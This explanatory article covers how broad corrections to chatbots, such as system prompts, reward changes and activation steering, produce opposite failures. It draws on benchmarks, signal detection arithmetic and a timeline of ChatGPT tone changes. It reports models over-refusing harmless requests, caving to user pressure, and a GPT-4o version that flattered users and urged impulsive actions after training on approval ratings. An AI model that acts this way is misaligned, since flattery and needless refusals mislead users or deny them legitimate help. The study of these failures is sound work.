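# Broad Corrections to AI Behavior and the Opposite Failures They Can Cause

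## What broad behavioral steering is and which failures oppose each other

Suppose a company finds that its chatbot flatters people. It adds an instruction to the start of every conversation telling the chatbot to agree less, and the chatbot begins to dispute things its users have right. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) reports an experiment with a similar result. Instructions aimed only at deference to the user also made language models less willing to accept claims from an expert, a textbook or a tool, even though half of those claims were correct.

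The added line is a *broad correction* (sometimes called global steering), a change meant to shift a model's behavior in all or nearly all conversations. Developers make such changes routinely. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, a dated log of changes to the models behind ChatGPT, list at least five adjustments of tone or style between January and May 2026.

The *target failure* is the unwanted behavior that a correction is meant to reduce, and the *opposite failure* is the error at the other end of the same scale. Some of the opposite failure is nearly always present, both before and after the correction. *Overshoot* occurs when the correction goes so far that the opposite failure exceeds what the developer judged acceptable. A *side effect* is a change in some other quality. In June 2025, OpenAI withdrew a version of its o4-mini model meant to improve the length of answers because its monitoring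 tools flagged more content. The increase in flagged content was a side effect because it was a change in something other than answer length.

### Where a chatbot's behavior comes from

Building a chatbot starts with pretraining, in which a developer trains a neural network to predict the next word, or piece of a word, across an enormous body of text. The resulting base model will continue any text, but it doesn't behave consistently. Given a question, it might answer or produce five more questions in the same style. Most of the chatbot's knowledge comes from pretraining, which takes months of computing, so developers don't repeat it just to change the chatbot's tone.

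The developer then trains the base model on example conversations that contain good answers, a step called supervised fine-tuning. At OpenAI, people or existing models write those answers, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Reinforcement learning follows. The model receives a prompt and writes responses, a set of reward signals scores them, and training adjusts the model's weights (the billions of numbers inside the network) so that high-scoring responses become more likely. If the developer combines the signals in the simplest way, as a weighted sum, the total reward for a response $y$ to a prompt $x$ is

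$$R(x,y) = w_1 r_1(x,y) + w_2 r_2(x,y) + \dots + w_k r_k(x,y),$$

where each $r_i$ scores one quality and $w_i$ sets how much that quality counts. OpenAI lists among its qualities whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it.

Nothing in that sum controls flattery directly. A developer can add a signal that penalizes flattery, or give user approval less weight, but training then pushes the model toward whatever earns the highest total. If the graders behind the new signal tend to treat any objection as a sign of honesty, the model will object more often. Adding a signal also weakens the influence of the existing ones, which was part of OpenAI's explanation for its flattery problem in April 2025.

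Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning affect every conversation, even when the training examples cover only a few topics, because the model uses the same weights for all of them. It is hard to know in advance how much the training will change behavior outside those examples. Such updates are moderately frequent. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, often combining many small adjustments that it had first tested separately.

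The *system prompt*, by contrast, changes no weights. It consists of standing instructions in ordinary language that the developer places before every conversation, and the model processes them along with the user's messages. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public description of how the company wants its models to behave, separates system messages, which come from OpenAI, from developer messages, which come from whoever builds an application on its models. People commonly call both the system prompt. The document also ranks instructions by authority, with fixed root rules first, then system, developer and user instructions, and last the guidelines, which context alone can override. A correction's rank therefore affects what can override it. If a user asks for a realistic pirate, that request overrides a guideline against swearing, even if the user never mentions swearing, but it would not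 override a system-level rule.

A system prompt applies to every conversation in the product that uses it, but it may not apply to customers who build on the same model with different instructions. It is also quick to change. When OpenAI concluded on a Sunday in April 2025 that its new model was too flattering, it edited the system prompt that night. It began restoring the previous model on Monday, which took around 24 hours.

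It is also possible to intervene while the model is running. As the network processes text, each layer represents each word as a long list of numbers, its *activations*. Researchers can estimate a direction in this space that goes with a behavior, typically by averaging the activations over examples that show the behavior and subtracting the average over examples that do not. They then add some multiple of that direction as the model writes:

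$$h' = h + \alpha v,$$

where $h$ is the original activation, $v$ the direction, and $\alpha$ the strength, negative if the aim is to suppress the behavior. The change takes effect at once and disappears when the operator sets $\alpha$ to zero. While it is on, it applies wherever the operator has put it, usually to every reply regardless of subject. The method requires access to the model's internals, so outside researchers mostly study it on open-weight models, the kind anyone can download.

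### The opposed pairs

Five pairs account for most of the complaints that lead to broad corrections. The examples below are invented.

| Failure | Example | Opposite failure | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful compliance | Explains how to get into a neighbor's email account | Over-refusal | Will not explain how to "kill" a frozen computer program |
| Sycophancy | Calls a business plan brilliant when its costs exceed its revenue | Reflexive disagreement | Defends a wrong date after the user quotes an encyclopedia |
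| Coldness | Answers news of a parent's death with a list of paperwork | Gushing warmth | Greets a question about printer ink as a wonderful one |
| Blandness | Asked for a rude birthday toast, writes a greeting card | Offensiveness | Asked for a birthday toast, mocks a guest's ethnicity |
| Verbosity | Spends six hundred words on whether ketchup belongs in the fridge | Answers too short to be useful | Replies "usually" when asked if two medicines are safe together |

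Researchers have studied refusal longest. *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026) describes over-refusal as a side effect of safety training, in which a model rejects harmless requests that look risky. It is an opposite failure in the sense used above, because safety training moves the model along the refusal scale. Test sets for over-refusal consist of prompts that contain alarming words but are harmless in context, like the one about the frozen program in the table. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026), a large audit of language models, examines over-refusal and harmful compliance together, on the view that measuring only one gives a partial picture. For example, a model that refuses everything would get a perfect score for avoiding harmful compliance.

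The two errors oppose each other because the model cannot perfectly tell harmful requests from harmless ones. It behaves as if it had a *threshold*, a level of suspicion above which it refuses. Lowering the threshold makes it refuse more harmful requests, but also more harmless ones. Better *discrimination*, the ability to tell the two kinds of request apart, can reduce both errors at once. The errors oppose each other when a correction moves the threshold without improving discrimination.

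Sycophancy is harder to identify, because changing one's mind after an objection is sometimes right. Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, distinguish two cases in which a model changes its answer after the user responds. In the first, a model correctly says that Brendan Canty is a musician, then switches to poet when the user asks whether it is sure. In the second, a model attributes a violin concerto to Tchaikovsky, then changes its answer to Max Bruch when the user supplies a reference note about Bruch's concerto. A correction that only makes the model change its answers less often will prevent some changes of both kinds.

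Shapira and colleagues argue that a change of answer should be judged by the support available at the time, because an unsupported assertion can happen to be true and good evidence can point to a wrong answer. On that view, a model can reasonably keep its answer when a user says only "you're wrong", even if the user later proves correct. A fair test of reflexive disagreement must therefore include some support for the user's claim.

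The remaining pairs depend more on taste and on what the user asked for. A toast that delights one audience may offend another. Length should fit the task, and Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026) reports that the default ChatGPT model of May 2026 was supposed to match "the scale of the task". Warmth is related to sycophancy but distinct from it, since a warm reply can tell the user that the plan will fail and a curt one can endorse a falsehood. If a developer makes a model friendlier and it also starts agreeing too much, the extra agreement is, strictly speaking, a side effect, though the user may not care about the distinction.

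OpenAI already recognizes dangers on both sides in its guidance. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that the company reorganized its Model Spec around five values in October 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a passage from the new version that faults both a model that "optimizes for immediate approval" and one that secretly decides what a person really wants, which risks paternalism. A written aim does not determine how a model behaves, and OpenAI acknowledged in the 2025 version that its production models did not yet fully match the document.

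### Why a change that applies everywhere is different

A developer can often correct how a chatbot handles one kind of request without changing how it handles others. If it gives bad advice about stopping a medicine, new training examples or a rule about that subject can address the problem, and most of any damage the fix causes will be limited to conversations about medicines. In 2025, OpenAI took a partly conditional approach to users in distress by using an automatic router to send sensitive parts of conversations to models better suited to them. A router can make mistakes, but when it works correctly, it doesn't affect unrelated requests, such as one for a pancake recipe.

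A broad correction acts on all of a model's traffic, although the failures that prompted it make up only a small part. Suppose a chatbot holds 100 million conversations a day and flatters the user excessively in one of every 200, or 500,000 in total. A new instruction prevents 80 percent of these failures, or 400,000. But it also affects the 99.5 million conversations that had no problem. If it causes a needless objection in half a percent of those, it creates 497,500 new failures, more than it prevented.

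More generally, let $p$ be the share of conversations with the target failure, $r$ the share of those that the correction repairs, and $q$ the rate at which it spoils conversations that were fine. The correction creates more failures than it removes when

$$q(1-p) > rp.$$

With the numbers above, the balance tips once $q$ passes about 0.4 percent. The rarer the original failure, the smaller the error rate that cancels the benefit. The count treats all failures as equally bad, which they seldom are. Someone worried about a chatbot that encourages a delusion might accept a great many needless objections to prevent one such conversation, and would be right to. (Whether a correction has overshot is a separate matter, which depends on the limit the developer set.)

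An error rate of half a percent is also easy to overlook. The developer is watching the conversations that caused the complaints, and those have improved. The new failures are spread thinly over millions of exchanges about homework and spreadsheets, where nobody was looking for problems, and a user who meets one odd objection will probably just rephrase the request.

Users also want different things from the same default. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week in spring 2025 and said that no single default could suit them all. A change that suits one group better suits another worse, even if it works as designed. Letting users choose a tone eases this problem for warmth and length, but does much less for harmful compliance, where the user's preference may be the problem.

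### Is overshoot predictable?

If a model uses the same internal components to agree with false claims and to accept true ones, a crude attempt to suppress the first should also weaken the second. Ma and colleagues found substantial overlap between the components that drive the two. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) found that a direction meant to isolate sycophancy tracked agreement in general. That would make the opposite failure, rejecting true claims, a foreseeable side effect of the method.

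Other results suggest that a correction does not always cause the opposite failure. In *SWAY* (2026), a plain instruction not to be sycophantic had very uneven effects across models, and for some it did nothing or made the sycophancy worse. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) reports that caving to the user and correcting one's own mistakes rise and fall together when a model has no space to finish its reasoning, but not when it does. The trade-off between reducing caving and preserving self-correction may therefore depend partly on the test conditions.

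Well-known cases from real products are a poor guide to how often broad corrections cause the opposite failure, because a chatbot that swings from one excess to another gets more attention than a change of tone that works. For example, when OpenAI made its GPT-5 model warmer after users called it cold, its internal tests showed no increase in flattery, according to The Decoder. Few people remember results like this, though a company's own test of one quality doesn't prove that nothing else went wrong. Complaints have the same bias. In *Please don't retire GPT-5.1 Thinking*, a thread on OpenAI's user forum, people describe a ChatGPT that adds generic objections to statements they had already qualified. They may well be right about their own conversations, but the thread doesn't show how many other users noticed no such problem.

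Even if pushing a model away from a failure tends to increase the opposite failure, it doesn't follow that developers who make broad corrections usually go too far. A developer who knows about the trade-off could stop early or deliberately accept some of the opposite failure, and neither would be overshoot. Experiments can test for the trade-off directly by measuring both failures before and after a correction. Testing whether developers usually overshoot requires a list of corrections that includes those that caused no noticeable problems. It also requires a record of what each developer was aiming for, which companies seldom publish.

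## Measuring both errors and recognizing an overshoot

A developer that keeps such a record still has to turn complaints like "it refuses too much" into numbers it can compare. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out faint signals from noise, explains why the developer needs two numbers and how a single setting can change both.

### One threshold, two error rates

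Suppose a model scores every request by how suspicious it looks and refuses those above a threshold $c$. Harmful requests tend to score higher than harmless ones, but the scores overlap. A shopkeeper who asks about common shoplifting methods may look more suspicious than a thief who asks when a store is busiest. Refusing a harmless request is a *false positive*, and answering a harmful one is a *miss*.

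The simplest version of the theory assumes that the scores in each group follow a normal (bell-shaped) curve and that both curves have the same spread. Take that spread, the standard deviation, as the unit of measurement and put the average harmless score at zero. The average harmful score is then $d'$ (pronounced "d prime"), which serves as the measure of discrimination. The two error rates are

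$$\text{false positive rate} = 1 - \Phi(c), \qquad \text{miss rate} = \Phi(c - d'),$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a standard normal curve that lies below $x$.

The best threshold depends on how common harmful requests are and how bad each kind of mistake is. One ratio combines them:

$$b = \frac{\text{cost of a false positive} \times \text{harmless share}}{\text{cost of a miss} \times \text{harmful share}}.$$

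Total cost is lowest where a tiny further cut in the threshold would add as much cost in false positives as it saves in misses. At that point the harmful curve is $b$ times as high as the harmless one. For normal curves of equal spread, the ratio of the heights at $c$ is $e^{d'c - d'^2/2}$. Setting this equal to $b$ and taking logarithms gives

$$c^* = \frac{d'}{2} + \frac{\ln b}{d'}.$$

When $b$ is 1, the best threshold lies halfway between the two averages. Costlier misses pull it down, so the model should refuse more.

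In this illustrative example, a model receives 100,000 requests, of which 1 percent are harmful. Its $d'$ is 2, and a miss is as bad as 100 false positives, so $b$ is 0.99 and the best threshold is almost exactly 1.0. The table counts each miss as 100 false positives.

| $d'$ | Threshold | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests answered | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.0 | 2,250 | 500 | 52,300 |
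| 2 | 1.0 | 15,700 | 159 | 31,600 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 30,500 | 67 | 37,200 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 6,600 | 67 | 13,300 |

Suppose the model starts with a threshold of 2.0 and answers half of harmful requests. After some bad press, the developer lowers the threshold to 0.5, which makes the model refuse 31 percent of harmless requests. If the developer had decided beforehand to accept at most 20 percent, the correction has overshot, but it is still a large improvement because the total cost has fallen from 52,300 to 37,200. Restoring the old threshold in response to the new complaints would therefore be worse than leaving it at 0.5. The correction would do more harm than good only if the threshold fell to about zero, where the model refuses half of all harmless requests.

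Much of this depends on how bad a miss is compared with a false positive. If a miss is only ten times as bad, the best threshold is about 2.1, so the original setting was nearly right, and moving to 0.5 more than quadruples the total harm. If a miss is 1,000 times as bad, the best threshold is slightly below zero, and a developer who stops at 0.5 hasn't gone far enough. Two people who agree on every error rate can therefore still disagree about whether a chatbot overcorrected, because they weigh misses differently.

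Contrary to a common argument, the model also shows that a system isn't necessarily too strict when most of its refusals are wrong. At the best threshold in the example, about 19 of every 20 refusals are of harmless requests, a precision of 5 percent. This happens because harmful requests are so rare, and no other threshold would do better given how the example weighs the two errors.

Better discrimination can reduce both errors. With a $d'$ of 3 and a threshold of 1.5, each error rate is less than half of what it was at the best threshold for a $d'$ of 2.

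Real chatbots have no suspicion score that anyone can read off, and harm surely isn't a single scale. It is still possible to estimate both quantities from how often a model refuses. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, did so for 13 models. They put the same requests to each model under 72 system prompts, which varied in what they told the model to put first (answering directly, refusing, asking for clarification and so on) and in how much detail they gave. From the share of unsafe requests the model refused, $H$, and the share of safe ones it refused, $F$, they calculated

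$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad \text{criterion} = -\tfrac{1}{2}\left[z(H) + z(F)\right],$$

where $z$ is the inverse of $\Phi$. The criterion is the threshold as counted from the midpoint between the two curves, or $c - d'/2$ in the notation above.

All 13 models had a lower criterion under prompts that stressed refusing (0.302 on average) than under prompts that stressed answering (0.553). For a model with a $d'$ of 2.4, about the average, switching from the answering prompts to the refusing ones would raise refusals of safe requests from 4 to 7 percent and cut answers to unsafe requests from 26 to 18 percent. The switch had smaller effects on discrimination, improving it in some models and worsening it in others. More detailed instructions also made the models more likely to refuse, but did not reliably make them better at telling safe requests from unsafe ones.

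So system prompts seem to work mostly by changing the threshold, and the model applies to broad corrections only if they do. However, the labels behind these numbers are rough. A small language model classified the responses, and a human rater agreed with the final label on only 69 percent of a sample of 105. The calculation also counts a clarifying question or a safe alternative as a failure to refuse, though either may be the best reply to an unsafe request.

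### Telling an overshoot from other outcomes

Developers can set a limit for each type of error, even though few could say how many needless refusals are as bad as one harmful answer. Before releasing a new version, the developer writes down which responses count as errors, the highest rate it will accept for each type, and the requests on which it will measure them. It then runs the old and new versions on those requests.

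| What the comparison shows | Outcome |
|---|---|
| The opposite failure increased but stayed within its limit | A chosen trade |
| The correction pushed the opposite failure past its limit | An overshoot |
| A quality outside the corrected scale got worse | A side effect |
| The rates moved because the developer changed its mind about which responses are errors | A changed target |
| The averages are within their limits, but different groups of users have opposite complaints | Users who want different things |

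Several of these can be true of one release. It makes sense to check first whether the target has changed, because a limit on over-refusal means little if the definition of a harmless request has changed. The developer can check by scoring both versions of the model under the old definition and again under the new one.

Writing the limits down beforehand matters because afterwards a developer can describe almost any result as a deliberate tradeoff, and a critic can call the same result an overshoot. The test set also has to be large enough to detect error rates near the limit. In the previous section's example, a broad correction did more harm than good once it spoiled about 0.4 percent of ordinary conversations. That is one refusal in a test of 250 harmless prompts, and a model that refuses none of them could still have a true refusal rate above 1 percent.

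Anthropic described this kind of trade-off when it released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. It said it had tuned the model's safeguards conservatively, so they would sometimes catch harmless requests and pass them to a less capable model. It also said the safeguards would trigger in fewer than 5 percent of sessions on average. Because Anthropic disclosed this at launch, the later complaints are easier to judge. But the 5 percent figure includes both justified and mistaken triggers, and it is a rate Anthropic had measured or expected, not a limit on mistakes.

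The figure also depends heavily on who is asking. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Fable 5 refused about 35 percent of the tasks on Agents' Last Exam, a test of long assignments. Vals AI, a testing firm, found that it refused nearly all questions about biology and cybersecurity. Both results are consistent with Anthropic's average, since most sessions involve neither subject. That average is therefore of little use to a biologist, and a developer that cares about serving biologists needs to set a separate limit for them.

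Refusals can also fall because a developer changes what it allows. Anthropic later released Claude Opus 5 with the same safeguards as Fable 5, except that anyone could now use the model to look for vulnerabilities in source code. If security researchers met fewer refusals afterwards, part of the drop came from that decision, and not all of it from the model getting better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. Nor would the drop prove that the earlier rule had been an accident.

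### Test sets that cover both ends

Researchers built the early tests of over-refusal because existing safety tests mostly counted harmful answers. Paul Röttger and colleagues introduced XSTest in 2023. It has 250 safe prompts, many containing alarming words, and 200 unsafe prompts, many of them close variants of the safe ones with a harmful meaning. A model that reacts only to the word "kill" will do badly on one set or the other. *OR-Bench* (2024) used an automated pipeline to mass-produce safe prompts that seem harmful. Its examples include "What is Harry Potter's criminal history?" and the shopkeeper's question about shoplifting.

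*The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff*, the 2026 audit that examined over-refusal and harmful compliance together, ran these two sets and two others on more than 20 open-weight models, producing over 7.1 million responses. Two language models from different developers labeled each response a refusal, a safe answer or an unsafe answer.

Across all the models tested on OR-Bench, the rate of refusing harmless prompts had almost no correlation (−0.032) with the rate of giving unsafe answers to harmful ones. Llama-3-8B and DeepSeek-R1-7B erred in opposite directions. Llama-3-8B refused 11.12 percent of harmless prompts and gave unsafe answers to 0.30 percent of harmful ones, while DeepSeek-R1-7B's rates were 0.26 and 29.71 percent. Qwen-2.5-7B had low rates of both errors, at 0.80 and 0.16 percent, so a model can avoid unsafe answers without refusing many harmless prompts. Airavata-7B, a model for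 Indian languages, had high rates of both, at 40.70 and 11.70 percent.

The audit concludes from this that the two failures are independent and do not trade off in any predictable way. That seems right for differences between models, but it doesn't follow for a correction to one model. Models differ in both discrimination and threshold, so a set of them can easily show no correlation between the two failures, even if lowering the threshold of any one model would raise its over-refusal. Testing for that effect requires changing a single model and measuring it twice, as Gupta and Tanwisuth did.

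The audit also shows that over-refusal rates depend on the prompts used. Airavata's rate was 40.70 percent on OR-Bench but 1.56 percent on XSTest, while Teuken-7B, a European model, had rates of 4.62 and 11.11 percent. The same model might therefore meet a developer's limit on one set of prompts and exceed it on the other. Averages also hide differences between topics. Llama-3.1-8B refused 8.61 percent of the harmless prompts in ToxiGen, a set of statements about demographic groups, but 16.32 percent of those that mentioned Jewish people.

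Harmful compliance was harder to measure consistently than over-refusal. The two judges' over-refusal rates correlated at 0.990 across models, but their harmful compliance rates correlated at only 0.356. For Llama-3.1-8B, one judge put harmful compliance at 0.11 percent and the other at 1.12 percent. They mostly disagreed about answers that gave partial help or included warnings. One of the researchers checked 50 cases of disagreement by hand and reportedly agreed with one judge in 47 of them and with the other in 41, which is impossible if the judges disagreed in all 50. Until this disagreement is resolved, a developer would do better to score both versions of its model with the same judge, and to rely more on the change in the rate than on the rate itself.

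### Two rates for sycophancy

Tests of sycophancy have had a similar gap. SycEval, a test from 2025, has a model answer questions in mathematics and medicine, then challenges each answer with rebuttals that range from a flat contradiction to an invented citation. It counts any resulting change from right to wrong or from wrong to right as sycophancy. *PARROT* (2025), which describes a related test, puts SycEval's overall rate near 58 percent and notes that most of these changes were from wrong to right.

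*FIGS* (2026) objects that SycEval uses one label for both giving in to pressure and accepting a valid correction, although SycEval does report changes from right to wrong and from wrong to right separately. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) used only changes from right to wrong, reasoning that the others are not clearly errors. Their method keeps good behavior out of the error count, but it would give a perfect score to a model that never changes its answer. A test can detect reflexive disagreement only if it includes users who are right.

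*Diagnosing and Mitigating Sycophancy and Skepticism in LLM Causal Judgment* (2026) reports a test of this kind, in which each of 500 mathematics problems came once with a wrong hint and once with a valid one. With a method that checks its reasoning, the model accepted none of the wrong hints but rejected 12 percent of the valid ones. With simpler methods, it accepted every valid hint but followed roughly 8 to 11 percent of the wrong ones. If both errors count equally, the checking method makes fewer of them than the best alternative only when more than about 60 percent of hints are wrong, and users' hints are hopefully wrong less often than that. However, rejecting a valid hint did not necessarily lead to a wrong answer, because the model then worked out the problem itself. This mostly added computing time, and the checking method had the highest overall accuracy.

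Other mitigations have done much worse on the second rate. *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025) describes a test on 1,000 questions that models had answered incorrectly. A simulated user offered the correct answer but admitted to being unsure. Models fine-tuned against sycophancy accepted between 27.4 and 46.7 percent of these corrections. Llama 2, one of these models, accepted 75.2 percent when researchers instead had it reason step by step, but that method did little to stop it from following false claims.

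The second rate can change how products compare. Shapira and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5 adopted a user's suggested answer 21 percent of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 78 percent. When an apparently reliable source made the suggestion, the figures were 27 and 98 percent. Half of the suggestions were correct, so Sonnet 5 was too trusting when it adopted nearly all of them, but Opus 5 must have rejected many correct ones when it adopted only about a quarter.

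One-sided questions can also hide damage, because a rate that is already near zero has no room to fall. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* tested a model on both sides of 25 topics. Before any intervention, the model almost never agreed that the Earth is flat, so a test using only the false side of such questions would have found no change afterward. On the true side, agreement fell by 20 percent. Testing both sides can also show that apparent flattery is a consistent answer. The model agreed 90 percent of the time when the user said books are better than movies, but it disagreed about as often when the user preferred movies.

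It is also possible to combine the two rates into a verdict on whether pushback helps a model or hurts it. Let $a$ be the share of questions that the model gets right at first, $k$ the rate at which it abandons right answers under pushback, and $f$ the rate at which it fixes wrong ones. *Room to Reconsider* derives the change in accuracy as

$$\Delta = (1-a)f - ak,$$

so pushback helps whenever $a$ is below $f/(f+k)$. With very short replies, the model Qwen3-4B abandoned 8.4 percent of its right answers and fixed 12.3 percent of its wrong ones. The break-even point was 59 percent, and since the model started at 66 percent, pushback lowered its accuracy slightly. With longer replies it abandoned more right answers, 13.6 percent, but fixed 43.2 percent of the wrong ones, and accuracy rose by 5.7 points. A developer watching only $k$ would have concluded that the longer replies made the model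 worse.

The user in that experiment objected without giving a reason, so $f$ measures whether the model rethinks when asked and doesn't show whether it accepts good evidence.

### Why a list of incidents cannot give a rate

These methods can show whether a particular correction overshot. Counting the known cases won't show how often corrections overshoot, because corrections that go wrong get more attention.

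In an invented example, companies make 200 broad corrections and 20 of them overshoot. Journalists and users write about 16 of the overshoots and 9 of the other 180 corrections. A researcher who gathers these 25 public cases finds that 64 percent are overshoots, although the true rate is 10 percent. The same list could also arise if 64 percent of all corrections overshot and every correction were equally likely to attract attention, so the researcher cannot tell from the list alone which situation produced it.

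Publicized incidents can also understate how often corrections overshoot. An overshoot that adds a needless caveat to one conversation in 200 may never make the news, because hardly anyone encounters it often enough to complain. Incidents are still useful for showing that a kind of failure can happen, and sometimes for tracing how it happened. To estimate how often corrections overshoot, one has to list the corrections before knowing how they turned out, for instance from a company's release notes, and then measure both errors for each.

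Companies' own test reports come somewhat closer to this. Anthropic publishes a system card, a long document of test results, with each major model. It usually covers both harmful answers and needless refusals, so there are results even for releases that nobody complained about. But the company chooses the tests, and because a new model changes many things at once, the results don't show what any single correction did.

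### Whether newer models improve on both errors

The records of several model families suggest that the trade-off is not fixed and that a new model can reduce one error without increasing the other. On OR-Bench, the audit found that harmful compliance fell from 4.30 percent in Qwen-1.5-7B to 0.33 percent in Qwen-2-7B, while over-refusal rose from 0.85 to 2.91 percent, much as if the developer had lowered the threshold for refusing. In the next version, Qwen-2.5-7B, both errors fell, over-refusal to 0.80 percent and harmful compliance to 0.16 percent. In the Llama family, over-refusal fell from 10.38 percent in Llama-2-7B to 3.67 percent in Llama-3.1-8B, while harmful compliance rose from zero to 0.46 percent, or three answers out of 655.

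Gupta and Tanwisuth's estimates of discrimination are consistent with this. Llama-3.1-8B, from 2024, had a $d'$ of 1.79, and Qwen-3.6-35B, from 2026, had 2.94. If both models refused 5 percent of safe requests, the older one would fail to refuse about 44 percent of unsafe requests and the newer one about 10 percent. Model size may explain some of that gap. The two lowest scores belonged to 2025 models that DeepSeek had trained to reason at length, so newer models don't always score higher. GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored between 2.88 and 4.08, but the researchers tested them on only 28 to 30 requests, too few to rank them.

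Anthropic found in 2025 that Claude Opus 4.1 responded harmlessly to 98.76 percent of harmful requests, up from 97.27 percent for Opus 4, while refusals of harmless requests rose from 0.05 to 0.08 percent. In the threshold model, achieving the same gain only by lowering the threshold for refusal would have raised those refusals to about 0.15 percent. The results therefore fit a slightly lower threshold combined with a slightly better ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones, though differences this small could be due to chance.

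Claude Sonnet 5 seems to have traded one error for the other on cybersecurity requests in Anthropic's coding tool. Anthropic reported that it refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more legitimate ones. The model was also markedly less sycophantic, and Anthropic's reservation about "wet blanket" responses suggests that the company was watching for the opposite failure there too. Fable 5.1 seems to have avoided the cybersecurity trade-off. Anthropic chose a wider safety margin because the model was more capable, and still got fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch.

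Progress of this kind can make an overshoot harder to spot. At its best threshold of 1.0, the illustrative model refuses 15,700 harmless requests and answers 159 harmful ones. If a new version raises $d'$ from 2 to 3 and the developer sets the threshold at 1.2, needless refusals fall to about 11,400 and harmful answers to 36. Because both errors have fallen, nobody has an obvious reason to object. But the best threshold for the new version is 1.5, where it would refuse only 6,600 harmless requests. If the developer had set a limit of 10 percent for needless refusals, the new version would exceed it, at 11.5 percent.

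## ChatGPT's changes of tone, 2025–2026

OpenAI changed the tone of ChatGPT's default model at least a dozen times between April 2025 and November 2026. Its release notes and test reports make this the best documented series of broad corrections to a chatbot. But OpenAI has not published limits on how much flattery or needless refusal it will accept, so outsiders cannot fully apply the overshoot test. They can check only whether the opposite failure grew and whether OpenAI later called the result excessive.

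| Date | Complaint behind the change | Change | Measured result OpenAI reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 25, 2025 | None cited | GPT-4o update that drew on users' ratings | None for sycophancy |
| April 28, 2025 | Flattery | Return to the earlier GPT-4o | None |
| August 2025 | Flattery | GPT-5 | Less sycophancy |
| A week later | Coldness | Warmer GPT-5 | No rise in sycophancy |
| January 22, 2026 | None cited | More conversational GPT-5.2 Instant | None |
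| February 10 | None cited | More measured GPT-5.2 Instant | None |
| March 3 | Needless refusals, preachiness | GPT-5.3 Instant | Safety, health and accuracy scores, but no refusal rate |
| March 16 | Teasing offers to say more | Revised GPT-5.3 Instant | None |
| May 5 | Long, cluttered answers | GPT-5.5 Instant | Fewer factual errors |
| May 28 | Too many bullet points | Revised GPT-5.5 Instant | None |
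| June 24 | None cited | GPT-5.5 Instant made "more fun" | None |
| August 6 | None cited | More focused GPT-5.6 Sol | Fewer factual errors |

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In its release notes for the April update, OpenAI described "subtle changes to the way it responds" that would make GPT-4o more proactive. The update was not meant to correct any particular failure. It reached all users over April 24 and 25. A week later, OpenAI acknowledged that besides flattering people, the new version had validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

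The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial individually, including better use of feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. These ratings are often useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users also tend to favor answers that agree with them. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

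Several changes can together cause a failure that none of them would cause alone. As an invented example, suppose an honest answer earns 0.30 points more total reward than a flattering one, and each of three changes reduces that lead by 0.12. After any one change, the honest answer still leads by 0.18, but after all three it trails by 0.06. During training, even a deficit this small can change the model's behavior a great deal.

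OpenAI's checks before release missed the problem. The new version did well on standard behavior tests, but none of the tests OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy. OpenAI also gave the new version to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. That was weak evidence, because the trial relied on thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, and a model that had learned to win approval would do well on those measures. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reaction and released it, a decision it later called wrong.

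On April 27, after two days of watching how people used the model, OpenAI made the emergency prompt edit described earlier. It began restoring the earlier version of GPT-4o the next day. OpenAI first blamed too much attention to short-term feedback, then gave its account of several interacting changes on May 2.

OpenAI clearly judged the flattery excessive, since it withdrew the model. The flattery would count as an overshoot only if the update had aimed to correct an opposite fault, such as coldness or needless disagreement. OpenAI described a more general aim of making the personality more intuitive and effective, so the flattery fits the definition of a side effect better. The company also did not publish figures comparing the two versions. The earlier GPT-4o was not especially candid either, as OpenAI's staff had been discussing its risk of sycophancy "for a while".

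### GPT-5 and GPT-5.2

When GPT-5 became the default in August 2025, it was less sycophantic than GPT-4o in OpenAI's tests, but many users found it cold. OpenAI released the warmer version about a week later. This time, OpenAI had tested for the problem the correction was most likely to cause, and the internal tests mentioned earlier showed no increase in flattery.

Warmth and sycophancy are separate qualities, so GPT-5's coldness was probably a side effect or a deliberate choice of style. The warmer version suggests that OpenAI could restore some friendliness without bringing back the flattery. If OpenAI had overcorrected for sycophancy itself, GPT-5 would have disputed users' correct claims, and OpenAI's reported results don't settle whether it did.

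Some users missed the flattery itself, so ChatGPT got worse for them when the correction reduced it. Quartz (2026) describes petitions to bring back GPT-4o from people who called it a best friend or a mirror because it often validated their choices. OpenAI still removed the model from ChatGPT in February 2026.

OpenAI continued to make ChatGPT warmer with GPT-5.1 in November 2025, then released GPT-5.2 in December. GPT-5.2 Instant, the faster version, drew two kinds of complaint. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026), it sometimes refused questions it could have answered safely, or answered in a preachy way. Its tone could also be "cringe", with unwarranted assumptions about users' feelings and lines such as "Stop. Take a breath."

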